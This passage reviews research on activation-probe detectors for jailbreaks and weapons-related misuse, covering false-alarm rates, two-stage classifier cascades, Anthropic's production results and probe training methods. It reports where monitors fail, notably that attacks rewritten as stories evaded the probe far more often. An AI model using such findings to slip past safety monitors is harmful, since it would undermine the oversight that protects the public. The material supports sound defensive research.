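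In one test, the team applied known jailbreak methods, such as adding an optimised string of characters, to the short attacks. The rolling-means probe missed 2.4% of the resulting prompts, compared with 8.6% of the plain attacks. The jailbreak methods may themselves have raised the probe's scores, but the team could not check this because the test did not include benign requests altered in the same way. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42.5% and the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%.

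### False alarms among a million prompts

Because jailbreaks are rare in real traffic, even a false-positive rate of 1% causes many false alarms for each jailbreak caught. If 100 of 1,000,000 prompts are jailbreaks, a detector with this false-positive rate and 90% recall catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 9,999 benign prompts. A reviewer would read about 112 flagged prompts for each jailbreak found.

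The number of false alarms falls only in proportion to the false-positive rate. *TrajGuard* (2026), a jailbreak detector that reads hidden states while the model generates its answer, sets its threshold at the 99.5th percentile of benign scores. A 0.5% false-positive rate would still produce about 5,000 false alarms in this example.

These false alarms may also fall mostly on a small group of users. Suppose that 2% of one million benign prompts are like the long code prompts in the Gemini tests and the rest are short. At the rates measured for the 20-head MultiMax probe, the detector would flag about 11,000 of the 980,000 short prompts and 16,400 of the 20,000 long ones. People with long documents would therefore get about 60% of the false alarms.

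A test on short benign prompts alone would predict about 11,200 false alarms, when the actual number would be about 27,400. A test set with the right share of long prompts would give an overall false-positive rate of 2.7%, but this average would hide that most long benign prompts trigger an alarm. The operator could raise the threshold for all prompts, but the detector would then miss more short attacks. Reporting false-positive rates by length would reveal the problem, and a separate threshold for long prompts might reduce it.

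### Passing uncertain prompts to a language model

An operator can avoid acting on every alarm by using the probe as a filter for a more expensive classifier. Kramár and colleagues accept a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flag it if the score is above an upper one, and send the rest to a language model. Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in this way gave a lower error than using Flash on every prompt, at about 1/50 of the cost.

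The error is a weighted average that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The lowest error came from sending a larger share of prompts to Flash. The paper gives this share as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

Anthropic tested a simpler version in its 2025 work on cheap monitors, which looked for requests about biological weapons, both plain and disguised. The first classifier clears any prompt below its threshold, and the second decides the rest. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost as

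total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the second classifier and passes on 5% of harmless prompts, the total is 5.1% of the cost of using the second classifier on everything. In their tests, the best two-stage systems cut costs more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The exact costs are confidential, so the published figures are illustrative.

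The choice of pooling mattered in this study too. The mean-pooled probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier tested. With a moving average over token scores, the probe performed between two classifiers that use about 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model. The harmless test prompts included many that sound harmful, so results on them don't measure how often the probe would flag ordinary users.

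Anthropic's next paper does report results on real traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It judges the user's prompt together with the model's answer as the model writes it. The probe is linear and reads hidden states from every layer. During training, it averages its scores over 16 tokens to get z(t), and the loss at each position has the weight

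w(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σₛ exp(z(s))

This gives most of the weight to positions where the probe predicts harm. A harmful exchange may open with harmless text, and ordinary training would push the probe to score that text as harmful. With these weights, the probe can give the opening a low score with little penalty, but a confident prediction of harm anywhere in a harmless exchange incurs a large penalty.

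The team trained the probe on synthetic exchanges labeled by a larger classifier, and a quarter of the available data was enough. The probe let through roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 jailbreak attempts from human testers, at a threshold that refused 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It nearly matched a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, a separate model that reads only the text. But the team cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so it did not test the probe at the lengths that caused problems for the Gemini probes.

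In December 2025, Anthropic ran the full system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system averaged the two scores with nearly equal weights. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries. That figure includes any correctly refused attacks, so the false-positive rate cannot be much higher. Used alone at the same threshold, the probe would refuse far too many queries, about 55,000 in a million compared with 500 for the full system.

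The table compares the system with three earlier ones from the same paper:

| System | Relative cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The probe's main benefit is that it reduces compute to about one-fortieth of what the single exchange classifier uses. Two of the systems without a probe refused slightly less traffic. Fixed test sets cannot measure how well a detector withstands attackers who adapt to it, so Anthropic also had people try to break the system. They found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

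### Expert discussion that resembles an attack

The Anthropic team also found that the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) examines why. It studies streaming probes, which score each token as it arrives, on exchanges about biological and chemical weapons, including jailbreak attempts. Biologists and chemists use many of the same terms as people who ask for help with weapons, and a few of these terms can raise the score enough to trigger an alarm. The false alarms persisted even though the training data contained many benign exchanges on these subjects.

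Their remedy is to require support from several windows of text. The probe averages its token scores over every window of 16 tokens, and the training score for an exchange is the mean of the eight highest window averages:

score = (1/8) × (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₈)

This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because neighbouring windows overlap and the eight highest can all come from one 23-token passage. A single token with an extreme score falls within 16 windows. If the surrounding scores are flat, the average of the top eight windows equals the maximum window score.

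A second change targets such spikes more directly. For benign exchanges, He and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss for variation among the window scores, weighting high-scoring windows more heavily, so an isolated spike on a technical term increases the penalty. They don't apply it to harmful exchanges, where the evidence may legitimately occur in separate places.

On the biological tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the new method reached an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.974 for Anthropic's probe design. He and colleagues report a much larger gain at the kind of threshold an operator would use, with a 35.55% improvement in recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

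The chemical tests compared the same harmful exchanges with several sets of benign text. The table uses the same logarithmic version of AUROC as Anthropic's work on low-compute monitors, under which random scoring would get about 2%.

| Benign text | Anthropic's probe design | New method |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, topics other than chemistry | 83.7% | 87.6% |
| WildChat, chemistry | 63.9% | 68.0% |
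| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 75.7% | 81.2% |
| MMLU, school and college science questions | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Chemistry conversations were much harder to distinguish from attacks than other conversations were, as the vocabulary explanation predicts. But the MMLU questions were easier to distinguish from attacks than conversations about other subjects, even though many of the questions use chemical terms. Their exam format may make them easy to recognise. A low false-positive rate on scientific questions therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on conversations between scientists.

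The new method improved on the earlier design in all four comparisons but did not remove the effect of topic. He and colleagues report that it still performs worse in long professional conversations full of technical terms, where many separate passages can look suspicious. Requiring several high-scoring windows helps little in such conversations.

### Text classifiers and private data

These studies test probes on real traffic, inputs of up to about a million tokens, and benign questions that experts chose because they resemble attacks. Few academic tests include any of these. But the studies compare probes mainly with other probes and with language models, so they don't show how well a classifier based on length or word counts would do on the same data.

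Comparisons with fine-tuned language models gave mixed results. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe from He and colleagues and a fine-tuned version of the model scored almost the same on biological exchanges (82.2% and 82.4% on the logarithmic measure). The probe did better on chemical exchanges (76.3% against 66.4%) and worse on general high-stakes conversations (66.5% against 74.0%). The probe has 262,000 trained parameters, while the fine-tuned classifier has about 90 million.

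In Anthropic's tests, combining the probe with the fine-tuned Haiku model stopped more attacks than either did alone, and their errors overlapped less than those of two text classifiers. The hidden states may therefore add information that the text classifier does not use. But the probe uses a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, which could explain some of the gain. The researchers chose the combination's weights using the test data, although equal weights worked nearly as well.

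Outside researchers cannot add the missing baselines, because the user traffic and most of the attack prompts are private. The companies could publish the scores of length-only and word-count classifiers without releasing any prompts.
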